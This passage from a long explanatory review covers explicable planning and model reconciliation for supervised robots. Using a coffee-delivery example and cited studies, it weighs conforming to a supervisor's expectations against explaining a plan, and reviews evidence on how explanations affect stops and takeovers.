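The penalty matters much more than the stopping point. With a penalty of 100, the robot should take the long route even if the supervisor watches only 1 task in 15. With a penalty of 10 and a stop after the first step, a watched attempt at the short route totals 11, one step plus the penalty, which is less than the 12 steps of the long route. The robot would then take the short route even if the supervisor were certain to stop it. That is a bad plan if anyone wants the coffee, so the penalty has to reflect the value of the goal as well as the robot's wasted effort.

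The stopping point matters more if the robot can try again, and a supervisor who is going to stop it anyway does less damage by stopping it early. Suppose the only penalty is that a stopped robot must retrace its steps and then take the long route, which is 12 steps. If it is stopped at step 3, the penalty is 3 + 12 = 15 steps and the break-even is 0.50. If it is stopped at step 1, the penalty is 13 and the break-even is 0.75. If it is stopped at step 5, the penalty is 17 and the break-even is about 0.38.

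### The standing cost of conforming

Above the break-even point, the robot takes the long route on every delivery. The short route would succeed, but the risk of a stop makes it the worse choice. Each delivery therefore takes 6 extra steps, even when nobody is watching.

The robot incurs this loss even when nobody stops it, and it is separate from the loss caused by actual stops. The next table shows both as averages per delivery, using a stop after 3 steps and a penalty of 20. Both are relative to the 6 steps the robot would need if nobody ever stopped it.

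| Monitoring rate | Robot's choice | Cost of actual stops | Standing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short route | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Short route | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Long route | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Long route | 0 | 6 |

At a monitoring rate of 0.2, the supervisor would stop 20 of every 100 deliveries, and anyone reviewing the robot's work could see the problem. At 0.5, there would be no unneeded stops, but the team would lose more. A low number of unneeded stops can therefore mean either that the supervisor and robot understand each other well or that the robot has given up its better plans.

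The supervisor may not notice the loss either. Her map shows only the long route, so a robot that takes it appears to be doing as well as it can.

The other tasks in the study by Zahedi and colleagues show how much the standing cost can vary. The break-evens below again assume that the supervisor stops the robot after it has spent 3 units and that the penalty is 20. The plan costs come from the robot's model.

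| Task | Expected plan | Optimal plan | Standing cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 2 (the coffee example) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 | 481 | Never conform |

A small detour is worth making even if the supervisor seldom watches, but a large one may not be worth making even if she always does. In the fourth task, the expected plan has a cost of 13 on the supervisor's map. The robot's map includes rubble with a very high cost to clear or cross, so the plan's actual cost is much higher. Even if she watched every time, following it would be worthwhile only if the penalty were more than 497.

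In the experiment, one group supervised a robot that always followed the expected plan. Over ten rounds, the robot's plans and the participants' watching time cost an average of 3,170 units per participant. Without the fourth task, the total could hardly have exceeded 200, since no other expected plan cost more than 17 and watching added about 3 a round. The size of the standing cost therefore depends mostly on the cost the researchers assigned to rubble. The experiment is good evidence that conforming can be very costly, but it does not show how costly it usually is.

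Conforming can also affect bystanders. To make drivers take over an automated car less often, Zhong and colleagues rewarded it for driving as its driver would. But human drivers tend to amplify disturbances in traffic, and a car that imitated them too closely could make the traffic behind it less stable, so the researchers had to reward it for smooth traffic too. In simulation, the resulting controller had over 12% fewer takeovers than one existing controller and 30% fewer than another, and reduced the disturbance.

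### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the model might be wrong, some of the stops counted here as losses would prevent failures, and the case for the short route would be weaker.

It also assumes that a supervisor who watches a surprising plan always stops it. Zahedi and colleagues build this into their cost formula, although elsewhere in the same work they say that a supervisor with more trust in the robot is less likely to stop it. We can allow for this by letting s be the probability that she stops the short route if she is watching. If she lets it continue, it costs 6 as usual, so its expected cost becomes

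6 + 17ws.

If she stops half of the surprising plans she sees, the break-even monitoring rate doubles to about 0.71. If she stops fewer than 35% of them, the robot should take the short route however often she watches. The overall chance of a stop, ws, limits the robot, and a supervisor can reduce it by watching less or by stopping fewer of the surprising plans she sees. A robot that assumes she stops all of them will conform more often than it needs to.

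The value of s should also depend on how surprising the plan is, but the original formula uses the same value whether a watched plan looks slightly wasteful or impossible.

Finally, the researchers assume that the robot can predict when the supervisor will step in. That proved hard in the web-agent study, but the exact moment makes little difference here because the expected penalty depends only on the average penalty for the work done before the stop. If the robot thinks she is equally likely to stop it after 1 step or after 5, the expected penalty is the same as for a certain stop after 3, provided that every step carries the same penalty. The penalty would vary for a robot that might be stopped in a doorway or a car that might be taken over while accelerating.

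Errors about whether she will stop the robot at all are more serious. With the original figures, a robot that conforms needlessly loses at most the equivalent of 6 steps. A robot that takes the short route when she is certain to watch and stop it has a total cost of 23 instead of 12, a loss of 11. With a penalty of 100, that loss rises to 91, while the loss from conforming needlessly stays at 6. An uncertain robot therefore has more reason to take the route the supervisor expects when missing the goal matters more.

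## Planning behaviour that the supervisor expects

The robot in the last section needed to know how often the supervisor watches and what a stop would cost in order to decide whether conforming was worthwhile. A designer may not know either figure. Explicable planning avoids this problem by having the robot add a separate cost for surprising the supervisor to the cost of the plan.

### Putting a price on surprise

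Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, consider all the plans that work in the robot's model. The robot chooses the one with the lowest total of

cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan.

The weight α is the extra cost the robot should accept to bring its plan one unit closer to the expected one. If α is 0, the robot ignores the supervisor's expectations and follows the optimal plan. If α is very large, it follows whichever workable plan is closest to the expected plan, almost regardless of cost.

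In the coffee example, suppose for illustration that the distance between the two routes is 6. The short route's total is then 6 + 6α. The long route is the expected plan, so its distance is 0 and its total is 12. The robot takes the long route, as expected, when α is greater than 1.

The weight α is hard to choose because cost and distance have different units. One way to set it is to use the expected-cost calculation, in which the risk of a stop added 17w to the cost of the short route, where w is the monitoring rate. The surprise term adds 6α, so the two are equal when α = 17w/6. This is about 0.57 if the supervisor watches 20% of the time and 1.42 if she watches half the time.

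A weight also lets the robot compromise. Suppose an 8-step route mostly follows the one the supervisor expects, so its distance from that route is only 2.

| α | Short route (6 steps) | Middle route (8 steps) | Long route (12 steps) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 12 | Short |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | Middle |
| 3 | 24 | 14 | 12 | Long |

The middle route is a good compromise only if the supervisor is less likely to stop the robot on it. If she stops the robot for any surprise, however small, the 2 extra steps achieve nothing.

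### Learning which actions make sense to people

To use this method, the robot must measure how far its plan is from the one the supervisor expects, but the expected plan comes from a model in the supervisor's head. Zhang and colleagues avoid reconstructing that model by asking people which of a robot's actions make sense to them and training a program to predict the answers.

They assume that people understand a robot by linking each of its actions to some task, such as collecting a sample. If a person can't link an action to any task, the action is inexplicable. A plan's explicability score is

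number of actions that people can link to a task / number of actions in the plan.

In one example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. An observer labels each action with the task she thinks it serves as it happens, without knowing what comes next. The rover drives to a resource and loads it, so she expects it to go to the storage area. It drives to another square instead, which she can still explain as a move towards something it has to observe. Then it drives straight back. She can't think of a task that this would serve, so she leaves the action unlabelled.

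The researchers used labelled plans to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence and takes neighbouring labels into account. Its inputs are each action and the state that follows. The robot can use the predicted labels to choose among several finished plans or to guide its search while planning. To guide the search, it adds a rough ending to each partial plan, predicts the labels for the whole sequence, and combines the resulting score with the estimated cost to decide which partial plan to extend.

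The first tests used a simulated rover with hidden errands that made its route look odd. A fixed rule supplied the labels, so the tests show that the program can learn a labelling scheme, but not that the scheme matches how people think. When the planner took into account how easily an observer could guess the next task, which also raised explicability, its plans averaged 24.6 steps instead of 23.1, about 6% longer.

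The researchers then used a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. To save effort, the robot might build its tower on top of a heavy block and move two light ones, even though a person would expect it to move the heavy block too.

The training set contained 23 hand-made plans for three-block towers. For the test, 13 people watched videos of the robot carrying out two plans for each of eight new problems, one with the lowest cost and one from the explicable planner. They labelled the actions and then scored each plan out of 10 for how understandable it was.

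| | Lowest-cost plans | Explicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could link to the task | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Mean score out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). But the researchers chose test problems in which the robot's plan was likely to look odd. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the lowest-cost plan was already the most explicable, so the average benefit in ordinary work would presumably be smaller.

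### Measuring distance from a model of the supervisor

Kulkarni and colleagues take a different approach, which suits workplaces with clear norms for how to do a job. They write the supervisor's model down and use it to generate expected plans. Their method has five steps:

1. They find all the optimal plans in the supervisor's model. Any of these could be the expected plan.
2. For each of a set of robot plans, they find the closest expected plan and measure three distances between the two.
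3. People watch the robot plans and mark each action as explicable or not. A plan's score is the share of its actions that they mark as explicable.
4. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict these scores from the three distances.
5. The robot searches for plans below a cost limit and keeps any that improve on the best predicted score so far.

In the first test, 20 licensed drivers rated 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car. They also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20, for example, wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The researchers built the supervisor's model from the majority answers.

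Ten people then rated plans for 13 new problems, and the explicable plan had a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan in every one. In seven problems, the explicable plan cost more. In the other six it cost the same, so the car only had to choose the right one of several lowest-cost plans. Meeting people's expectations therefore does not always raise a plan's cost. The coffee example does not show this because it has only one lowest-cost route.

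The second test used a delivery robot that carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The most efficient plan was to carry a drink and a device together, and the explicable plan was to make separate trips. Nine people rated plans for eight problems and again gave the explicable plans higher scores, although every explicable plan was less efficient.

The people in this second test may not have been missing anything. A cup could tip over and ruin the device, so separate trips may well be the better plan, and the robot's model left out that risk. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*, give a starker example, in which the most efficient way for a robot to darken a room is to break the light bulbs. In such cases, following people's expectations makes up for what the robot's model omits. This is an advantage of explicable planning, but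 it is separate from avoiding unneeded stops.

### Distances that disagree

The three measures used by Kulkarni and colleagues compare different features of two plans. For actions,

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans / number of actions in either plan).

This measure ignores the order of the actions. Causal link distance uses the same formula, but counts links between actions. For example, unlocking a door is linked to going through it, because the first action makes the second possible.

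State distance compares the two plans one step at a time. At each step, the distance is 1 minus the share of facts that the two states have in common. If one plan is longer, each of its extra steps counts as 1. The state distance is the total divided by the length of the longer plan.

These measures can disagree about the same behaviour. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that needs three sideways moves to change lanes. People expect it to turn on its indicator before the moves. If it turns on its indicator after them, it has still used the same four actions, so the action distance is 0. To calculate the state distance, suppose that a state consists only of the car's position and the indicator when it is on. The two versions have no facts in common after each of the first three steps and are identical after the fourth, so the state distance is 3/4, which seems closer to how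 a driver behind would see it.

State distance can also exaggerate how far a robot's behaviour departs from what the supervisor expects. Suppose the coffee robot pauses for one step and then takes the 12-step route exactly as expected. It stays one step behind, so its location never matches the expected one at the same moment. If location is the only fact in each state, the state distance is 1, the highest possible value, although a supervisor would hardly notice the pause.

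| Behaviour | Difference in cost, robot's model | Action distance | State distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car signals after changing lanes | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Robot pauses, then takes the expected route | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |

(The table gives every action a cost of 1.)

The difference in cost also depends on whose model we use. If the supervisor believes that the car cannot change lanes without signalling first, a plan with a late signal is impossible in her model, so the difference is infinite. The same is true of the short coffee route. Action and state distances never exceed 1, so a plan that looks impossible may score no higher than one that only looks roundabout.

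Combining the three distances helps predict people's scores, and a random forest does this better than a linear formula. In the car test, the linear formula explained 54% of the variation in scores, while the random forest explained 90%. For the delivery robot, the figures were 31% and 75%. The researchers do not say whether they calculated these figures on plans left out of the training data, so accuracy on new plans may be lower.

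### When the expected plan is impossible or unsafe

The supervisor may expect something the robot cannot do, so Kulkarni and colleagues use the supervisor's model only as a guide. The robot chooses among plans that work in its own model, and if the expected plan is not one of them, it looks for one that is close. The supervisor may still be surprised, but the robot won't attempt something it cannot do.

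An expected plan that is possible but dangerous is harder to deal with. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot handing a box to a person at a table. She expects it to put the box down close to her, but a cup is in the way. If the cup is empty, the robot can do as she expects. If it is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, and she may not be able to see whether it is full. With a large enough α, the robot would put the box near her in both cases.

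They replace the weight with a limit on how much the robot may sacrifice. Their models use rewards instead of costs, and the value of a way of behaving is the total reward it should earn on average, with later rewards counting for less. The robot maximises

value in the supervisor's model,

provided that, from every possible state,

value in the robot's model ≥ δ × the best possible value in the robot's model.

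If δ is 1, the robot must behave optimally and can use the supervisor's expectations only to choose between equally good options. If δ is 0.9, it can give up 10% of the best possible value to behave more as the supervisor expects.

A designer can sometimes work out a reasonable δ from the task. In one simulation, a robot could walk safely along the edge of a cliff, but the supervisor believed it might slip. The direct route had a value of 94 and the longest detour 90, ignoring the discount for later rewards. Setting δ to 90/94, or about 0.957, allows even the longest detour but excludes anything much worse.

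In a larger cliff simulation with δ set to 0.95, the robot moved away from the edge, but not as far as the supervisor expected. The researchers also tested a real robot that fetched a napkin for a person at a table. She expected it to put the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water restricted its arm. The robot's optimal plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, out of her way. With δ at 0.85, it drove round to her side of the table and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase first.

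If the designer lets the coffee robot take 50% more steps than the optimal plan, it has at most 9 steps, so it must take the short route and risk a stop. If the designer allows 100% more, it can take the long route that the supervisor expects. In the task with the costly rubble, almost any sensible limit would rule out the expected plan. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot should warn people when it can't find an explicable plan at a reasonable cost. The natural alternative is then for the robot to explain its plan.

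The word "safe" needs some care here, because the limit applies to average value. Suppose the robot really could fall off the cliff, which would cost it 100 points. A direct route with a 2% chance of a fall would have an average value of

0.98 × 94 − 0.02 × 100 = 90.1,

so it would still meet the 0.957 limit. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unsafe behaviour will show up as low value, and they leave other safety criteria to future work. A designer who wants to rule out rare disasters would have to give them a very large penalty or forbid them separately.

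The calculation is also slow. On a grid of only 4 by 5 squares with δ at 0.90, the faster of two exact methods took about 90 minutes on a laptop to find all three best solutions. A method that finds just one of them took less than a second.

### When the supervisor's model is unknown

Hanni and colleagues assume that the robot knows the supervisor's model. If it doesn't, the limit still controls how much the robot gives up, but the robot may make that sacrifice for behaviour that nobody expected.

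One response is to use examples to learn what people expect, as in the block-tower study. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) extends explicable planning to robots that learn by trial and error and whose actions have uncertain results. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) adds safety to the learning problem, to keep the risk low while the robot is still learning.

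The robot can also work with several possible versions of the person's model at once. In *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, Hanni and Zhang (2021) judge a plan by how likely it would be given what the robot believes about the person's model. They also allow the person's expectations to change as she watches, which suits a supervisor who can stop the robot at any step. But they note that the method does not work if the robot's set of possible models leaves out the kind of model the person has.

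Observer-aware planning does not need a single expected plan. Lepers and colleagues assume that the observer thinks the robot may be heading for one of several goals or moving at random. She updates the probability of each explanation after every observation. Behaviour is explicable if it keeps her probability of random movement low.

As an illustration, suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot is heading for the coffee room and a 10% chance that it is moving at random. It reaches a junction with four exits. She thinks a robot heading for the room would take the expected exit 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, while a robot moving at random would take each exit 25% of the time. If it takes the expected exit, the probability that it is moving at random falls to

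(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.97) = 3%.

If it takes one of the others, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 74%.

The supervisor reasoned in much the same way when a baffling turn made failure seem more likely. Here the robot does that calculation in advance and uses it to choose its route.

Lepers and colleagues also allow for an observer who can see only part of what the robot does, like someone watching through a few cameras. They tested this in a simulated maze with three possible goals, where the observer could see the robot only in one row of squares and when it reached its goal. The robot went straight to a visible square that lay on a sensible route to all three goals, which made it easier to understand. Over the whole journey, the probabilities that the observer gave to random movement added up to 1.05, compared with 1.51 for a robot that took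 a shortest route without considering the observer. The travel cost was the same to two decimal places.

The observer in these tests was simulated and updated her beliefs by the laws of probability. The robot knew exactly what she could see. She knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only about where the robot was and where it was going. The tests therefore show what a robot can do when an observer lacks information, but not when she is wrong about the layout.

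### When supervisors disagree

Even a model that fits one supervisor perfectly may be wrong for another. When Kulkarni and colleagues asked their 20 drivers whether a car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, 11 said no. The drivers also split 11 to 9 on how strictly a car should move over for a parked emergency vehicle. The researchers left both questions out of the supervisor's model.

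This is a reasonable way to build a single model, but the car must still either signal or not. If it follows the majority, 9 of the 20 drivers will see something they think is wrong. An average score can hide this, because a plan that half of the raters find sensible and half find baffling gets the same score as one that everyone finds slightly odd. The first plan might lead to stops from half of the supervisors, and the second to none.

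One solution is to learn a separate model for each supervisor. McPherson and colleagues did this with safe sets, a counterpart of explicable planning at the level of motion. This approach requires data from each supervisor, and in their experiment one cautious setting for everyone did at least as well. Another solution is to look for a plan that works for many supervisors at once, which is also relevant to deciding how much a supervisor needs to watch.

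### Ratings and stops

None of these studies of explicable planning counted how often people stopped a robot. The participants in the block-tower, car and delivery tests judged individual actions or whole plans. They were not responsible for the result and had no stop button. Hanni and colleagues and Lepers and colleagues reported no tests with participants.

People would plausibly stop an understandable robot less often, but we cannot calculate the number of stops from the ratings. The explicability score is the share of a plan's actions that are explicable, while a supervisor needs only one baffling action to stop the robot. A 5-action plan with one inexplicable action scores 0.8 and a 20-action plan with one scores 0.95, but each has one moment when she is likely to press the button. To predict stops, we would need to know how many plans had at least one inexplicable action, and how often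 people would stop the robot at that point instead of waiting.

The more direct evidence comes from work on motion. In the experiment by McPherson and colleagues, supervisors made 42% fewer unneeded interventions when the vehicles turned where the supervisors expected. Using their model of distrust, Zhong and colleagues also predicted fewer takeovers when a car drove more like its driver. Both studies concern moment-to-moment driving, in which people have strong intuitions about what should happen next. Supervisors may have much weaker expectations about the order in which a robot should stack blocks or deliver parcels, and may be more willing to wait before intervening.

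## Explaining the plan instead of changing it

When the coffee robot takes the long route to avoid surprising its supervisor, her map stays wrong, and the robot has to make the same detour next time. It could instead take the short route and correct her map. Researchers at Arizona State University introduced this approach, called model reconciliation, in 2017. The robot keeps its optimal plan and tells the supervisor enough facts to make that plan the best one in her model too.

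### Complete explanations

An explanation in this sense is a set of corrections to the supervisor's model. Each correction either adds a fact that she is missing or removes one that she wrongly believes. If π is the robot's plan, M is the supervisor's model and E is the explanation, then E is complete when

C(π, M + E) = the lowest cost of any plan in M + E.

In the coffee example, the robot only needs to tell the supervisor one fact, that the passage is open. The short route then has a cost of 6 in her model too, and no other plan has a lower cost.

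Some plans need a longer explanation. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (2019), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati gave the robot in the damaged building a distant spot to photograph. The commander expects it to use a passage that rubble has since blocked, but its best route runs through two openings that the collapse created. If the robot tells her only about the openings, she can see that its route would work, but her own still looks better. The robot also has to tell her a third fact, that her route is blocked.

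A robot could report every difference between the two maps instead of working out which ones matter. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that this could overload the commander with changes that have nothing to do with the route. They also consider reporting only the differences that affect the actions in the plan. This shows her that the plan works, but she may still think another is better. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in her model.

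### Finding the fewest facts

To find this explanation, the robot searches through versions of the supervisor's model:

1. It starts with her model as it stands and finds the cheapest plan in it.
2. If the robot's own plan costs no more than that, the corrections made so far are the explanation, and the search ends.
3. If not, the robot makes new versions of the model, each with one more difference corrected.
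4. It takes the untested version with the fewest corrections, finds the cheapest plan there, and returns to step 2.

The robot tests each correction alone before testing any pair, so the first explanation it finds is also the shortest. In the damaged building, one or two corrections are not enough, so the shortest explanation contains three.

Each test requires solving a planning problem, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of differences between the models. If the models differ in 10 ways and the answer contains three corrections, the robot may have to test 176 versions (1 with no corrections, 10 with one, 45 with two and 120 with three).

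A short explanation can also become invalid when the robot explains something else later. Suppose the robot justifies its route one day, and the next day mentions a newly opened door to justify a different trip. The supervisor may then think the door would have allowed a shorter route the day before, because she does not know that the corridor behind it is blocked. Researchers have defined a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains afterwards. It suits a robot that works with the same supervisor for months.

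### When an explanation pays

Suppose the explanation adds the equivalent of e steps. If it always prevents a stop, the short route totals 6 + e steps, compared with 12 for the long route. Without an explanation, the short route averages 6 + 17w steps, as before, where w is the monitoring rate.

The robot should therefore explain when e is less than both 6 and 17w. If the supervisor watches 20% of the time, e must be less than 3.4 steps, because taking the short route in silence loses only 3.4 steps on average. If she watches more than about 35% of the time, e must be less than the 6 steps that the robot saves by avoiding the long route.

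These limits apply to a single delivery. If the passage stays open and the supervisor remembers the explanation, it covers all later deliveries too. An explanation counted as equivalent to 15 steps is a poor choice for one delivery, but it is worthwhile by the third, when the robot has saved 18 steps compared with the long route.

The calculation is less favourable if explanations sometimes fail. Let q be the probability that an explanation persuades a watching supervisor to let the robot continue. The expected cost is then

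6 + e + 17w(1 − q).

If she watches half of the time and the explanation works half of the time, the remaining risk of a stop adds 4.25 steps, so the explanation must add fewer than 1.75 steps to beat the long route. Whether explaining is better than conforming is therefore highly sensitive to q, which depends on people.

### Explaining a little and conforming a little

A robot can also change part of its plan and explain the rest. In the damaged building, it could clear some rubble and follow a route closer to the one the commander expects. It would then have to explain only that her own route is blocked, which is two fewer facts than a full explanation requires, but clearing the rubble would take extra work.

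The 2019 method by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati chooses the plan and the explanation together. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the supervisor's corrected model. Among the pairs that meet both conditions, the robot picks the one with the lowest total of

number of facts explained + β × extra cost of the plan.

The extra cost is the plan's cost minus that of the robot's optimal plan, and the designer sets the weight β. Raising β makes the robot explain more and conform less, the opposite of raising the weight on surprise in explicable planning. In the coffee example, the short route scores 1 because it requires explaining one fact, and the long route scores 6β, so the robot explains when β is greater than 1/6.

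The maps in their user study show when a compromise makes sense. On average, the robot's optimal plan cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts, a balanced plan cost 8.5 and needed 1, and the plan people expected cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of maps, so the totals below are only an illustration.

| β | Optimal plan, 2.5 facts | Balanced plan, 1 fact | Expected plan, no facts | Robot's choice |
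|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.05 | Expected |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.15 | Balanced |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 10.5 | Optimal |

The algorithm, MEGA, uses much the same search as before but does not fix the plan in advance. It starts with the supervisor's model and corrects one difference at a time. For each version of the model, it finds the optimal plans, calculates their cost to the robot and the total, and keeps the version with the lowest total so far. The search stops at the first version whose optimal plan is also optimal for the robot, because the extra cost is then zero and any later version would need at least as many facts.

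The value of β does not affect which versions the robot has to examine, so the robot can keep the results and choose again if circumstances change, for example if its radio link becomes too weak for long messages.

Because the robot chooses the plan and the explanation together, it can pick whichever of several equally good plans is easiest to explain. It can also handle cases where no workable plan matches the supervisor's expectations. In the damaged building, for example, even the plan closest to those expectations requires the robot to explain one fact.

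Explaining a plan is not always less work than changing it. In one of the test problems, a Mars rover only has to drive to a viewpoint and take a photograph, but an observer with an outdated idea of the rover expects it to collect, transmit and unload samples first. A minimally complete explanation contains six facts, while doing what the observer expects takes five extra actions.

A faster version of MEGA checks only the first optimal plan it finds in each model, so it can miss good solutions. In tests on six problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the two models differed in 2 ways, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in 10. The slowest problem involved a robot bartender mixing drinks. The robot does this work before it starts the task, which might delay the task, but the supervisor would not have to wait for an answer after asking a question.

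### How people gave and used explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues first asked people to explain a robot's plan to a teammate with an outdated map. Participants saw the robot's map and plan alongside the teammate's map, which they corrected until the plan would make sense. The 12 people with no length limit mostly listed every difference. Another 10, asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People may therefore need a reason to be brief. Because the instructions told everyone to correct the map, the study does not show that people would explain plans this way unprompted. Some participants also wrote comments comparing the plan's cost with that of the alternatives.

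In a second study, 27 people played the external commander. Each saw 12 maps, each with a robot's plan drawn on it, and had to decide whether the plan was the best possible or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 to see an explanation. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan.

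People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an incomplete explanation showed only that the plan worked. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. The study shows that explanations help people recognise a good plan, but because none of the plans was impossible, it does not show whether explanations would also help people catch a bad one.

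People asked for explanations less consistently than the theory predicts. They asked about a third of the time even when the plan was the best on their own map, and when it looked second-best, they did not ask about 40% of the time. In the paper on MEGA, which uses the same participants, Chakraborti and colleagues put the latter figure at 20–25%, apparently because they counted only two of the maps. Some people asked often and others seldom, with few in between, which suggests that one value of β will not suit everyone.

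The theory assumes that the supervisor finds the best plan on her map, compares it with the robot's and notices any difference. These participants evidently did not always do this, even though the floor plan was simple and they were rewarded for care. A supervisor who misses a difference won't stop the robot, and one who wrongly sees a problem may stop it even when its plan is the best one on her map.

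Balanced plans prompted requests about as often as the robot's optimal plans, and expected plans prompted fewer. This comparison included only 12 responses to balanced plans and 13 to expected ones, but the pattern makes sense. A balanced plan lets the robot explain less, but it still looks wrong to the supervisor until she hears the explanation.

### Which actions to explain

A robot that explains every step would soon become tiresome, so it has to predict which steps will surprise someone. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 people from universities about a kitchen robot. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load used cups from a table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table, but it goes to open the dishwasher first because it cannot do so with its hands full.

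Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level.

They also rated how useful different explanations would be, again from 1 to 5.

| What the robot explains | Mean usefulness |
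|---|---|
| The facts behind this particular action | 4.38 |
| The same facts, plus an unnecessary later step | 4.06 |
| A long list of its current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

The low score for the overall goal makes sense because the user asked for the cups to go in the dishwasher, so she already knows the goal. She doesn't know that the door is closed. This fits well with model reconciliation, which also looks for the few facts that account for the surprise. However, the ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody in the survey was watching a robot or deciding whether to stop it.

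Wang and colleagues turned the results into a rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the next action in its plan is not on the list, the robot explains it before carrying it out, then adds it to the list. If the lists start empty, the robot explains everything once. To explain an action, it gathers the conditions that led to its current plan and names the step that will change them, such as opening the closed door.

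This is much faster than searching through models, but the results depend on how the designer describes the actions. If the coffee robot's plan is a series of moves, a move that follows another move is never surprising, so the robot would enter the short passage without explaining why. If each action names its destination, the robot would explain the turn the first time and never again, even to a supervisor who had forgotten. Wang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation but have not yet tried it with users.

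### Choosing the most informative steps

Sometimes the supervisor does not know what the robot is trying to do. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse worker who meets a robot in a corridor and asks for its plan. Robots usually describe their plans from the first step to the last. The first step may be going down the central corridor, and the worker learns very little from hearing this because most errands begin that way.

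The method picks the steps that best distinguish the robot's plan from the others the worker might have in mind. Suppose she thinks four plans are equally likely. If all four begin in the central corridor, mentioning the corridor leaves the probability of the right plan at 25%. If two of them end at the bottom door, mentioning the door raises it to 50%. If only one includes picking up a red circle, mentioning the circle raises it to 100%.

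In one test, 10 people read a robot's steps one at a time and tried to identify its goal from three options. When the most informative steps came first, people were right 85% of the time after reading 20% of the plan, or about two steps. To do as well, they needed about half of the plan when the steps came in reverse order, and almost all of it when the steps came in normal order.

This would not be enough for the coffee supervisor, who already knows the goal but has the wrong map. If the robot told her only that it was about to take the short passage, she would know its plan and be more certain that it was making a mistake. Persiani and Hellström assume that the listener understands how the task works in the same way as the robot, and is unsure only about the robot's beliefs and goal. When the supervisor's own beliefs are wrong, the robot has to correct them before a list of steps will help.

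### Do explanations reduce interventions?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how often people stop a robot when they are given explanations and when they are not. The closest evidence, from simulated cars, is mixed.

In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for two rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car gave vague spoken explanations. For example, it said it was stopping because of a traffic sign. On the other, it gave specific ones, such as saying that the traffic light was red. One of the 22 specific explanations harmlessly misidentified another car as a van.

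| Mean rating out of 7 | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 |

Only the last difference was significant (p = 0.037). Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers who understood the car's reasoning could compare it with what they would have done. One participant wrote that some of the car's decisions and explanations did not match their own choices and made them want to take control. An explanation can therefore give people a reason to disagree with the car, and that reason may sometimes be a good one.

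They also conclude that both kinds of explanation made passengers feel safer and less anxious. Many of the comments support this, but every ride included explanations, so the experiment did not measure how passengers felt without them. Passengers also could not take over. They only rated their urge to do so, so we don't know how many would have acted on it.

An earlier driving study did include rides without explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, drivers reported the same anxiety and mental workload whether the car explained itself before an action, afterwards or not at all. Asking for approval changed neither measure, and drivers thought a car that asked was less intelligent.

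*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti's 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, recorded real button presses. It uses "unnecessary intervention" to mean much the same thing as an unneeded stop. Thirty-six people rode in a simulated car, and some rides included buttons for informing the car of a problem or intervening. Half of the comparison was between spoken and written explanations. Spoken explanations led to slightly more trust, and people who liked the explanations pressed the buttons somewhat less, but neither result was significant. The people who liked the explanations may simply have been more comfortable with automation, since participants who had reported such comfort beforehand did intervene less.

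*The Impact of Concept Explanations* hints at what a good result might look like, although it is about an image classifier, not a robot.

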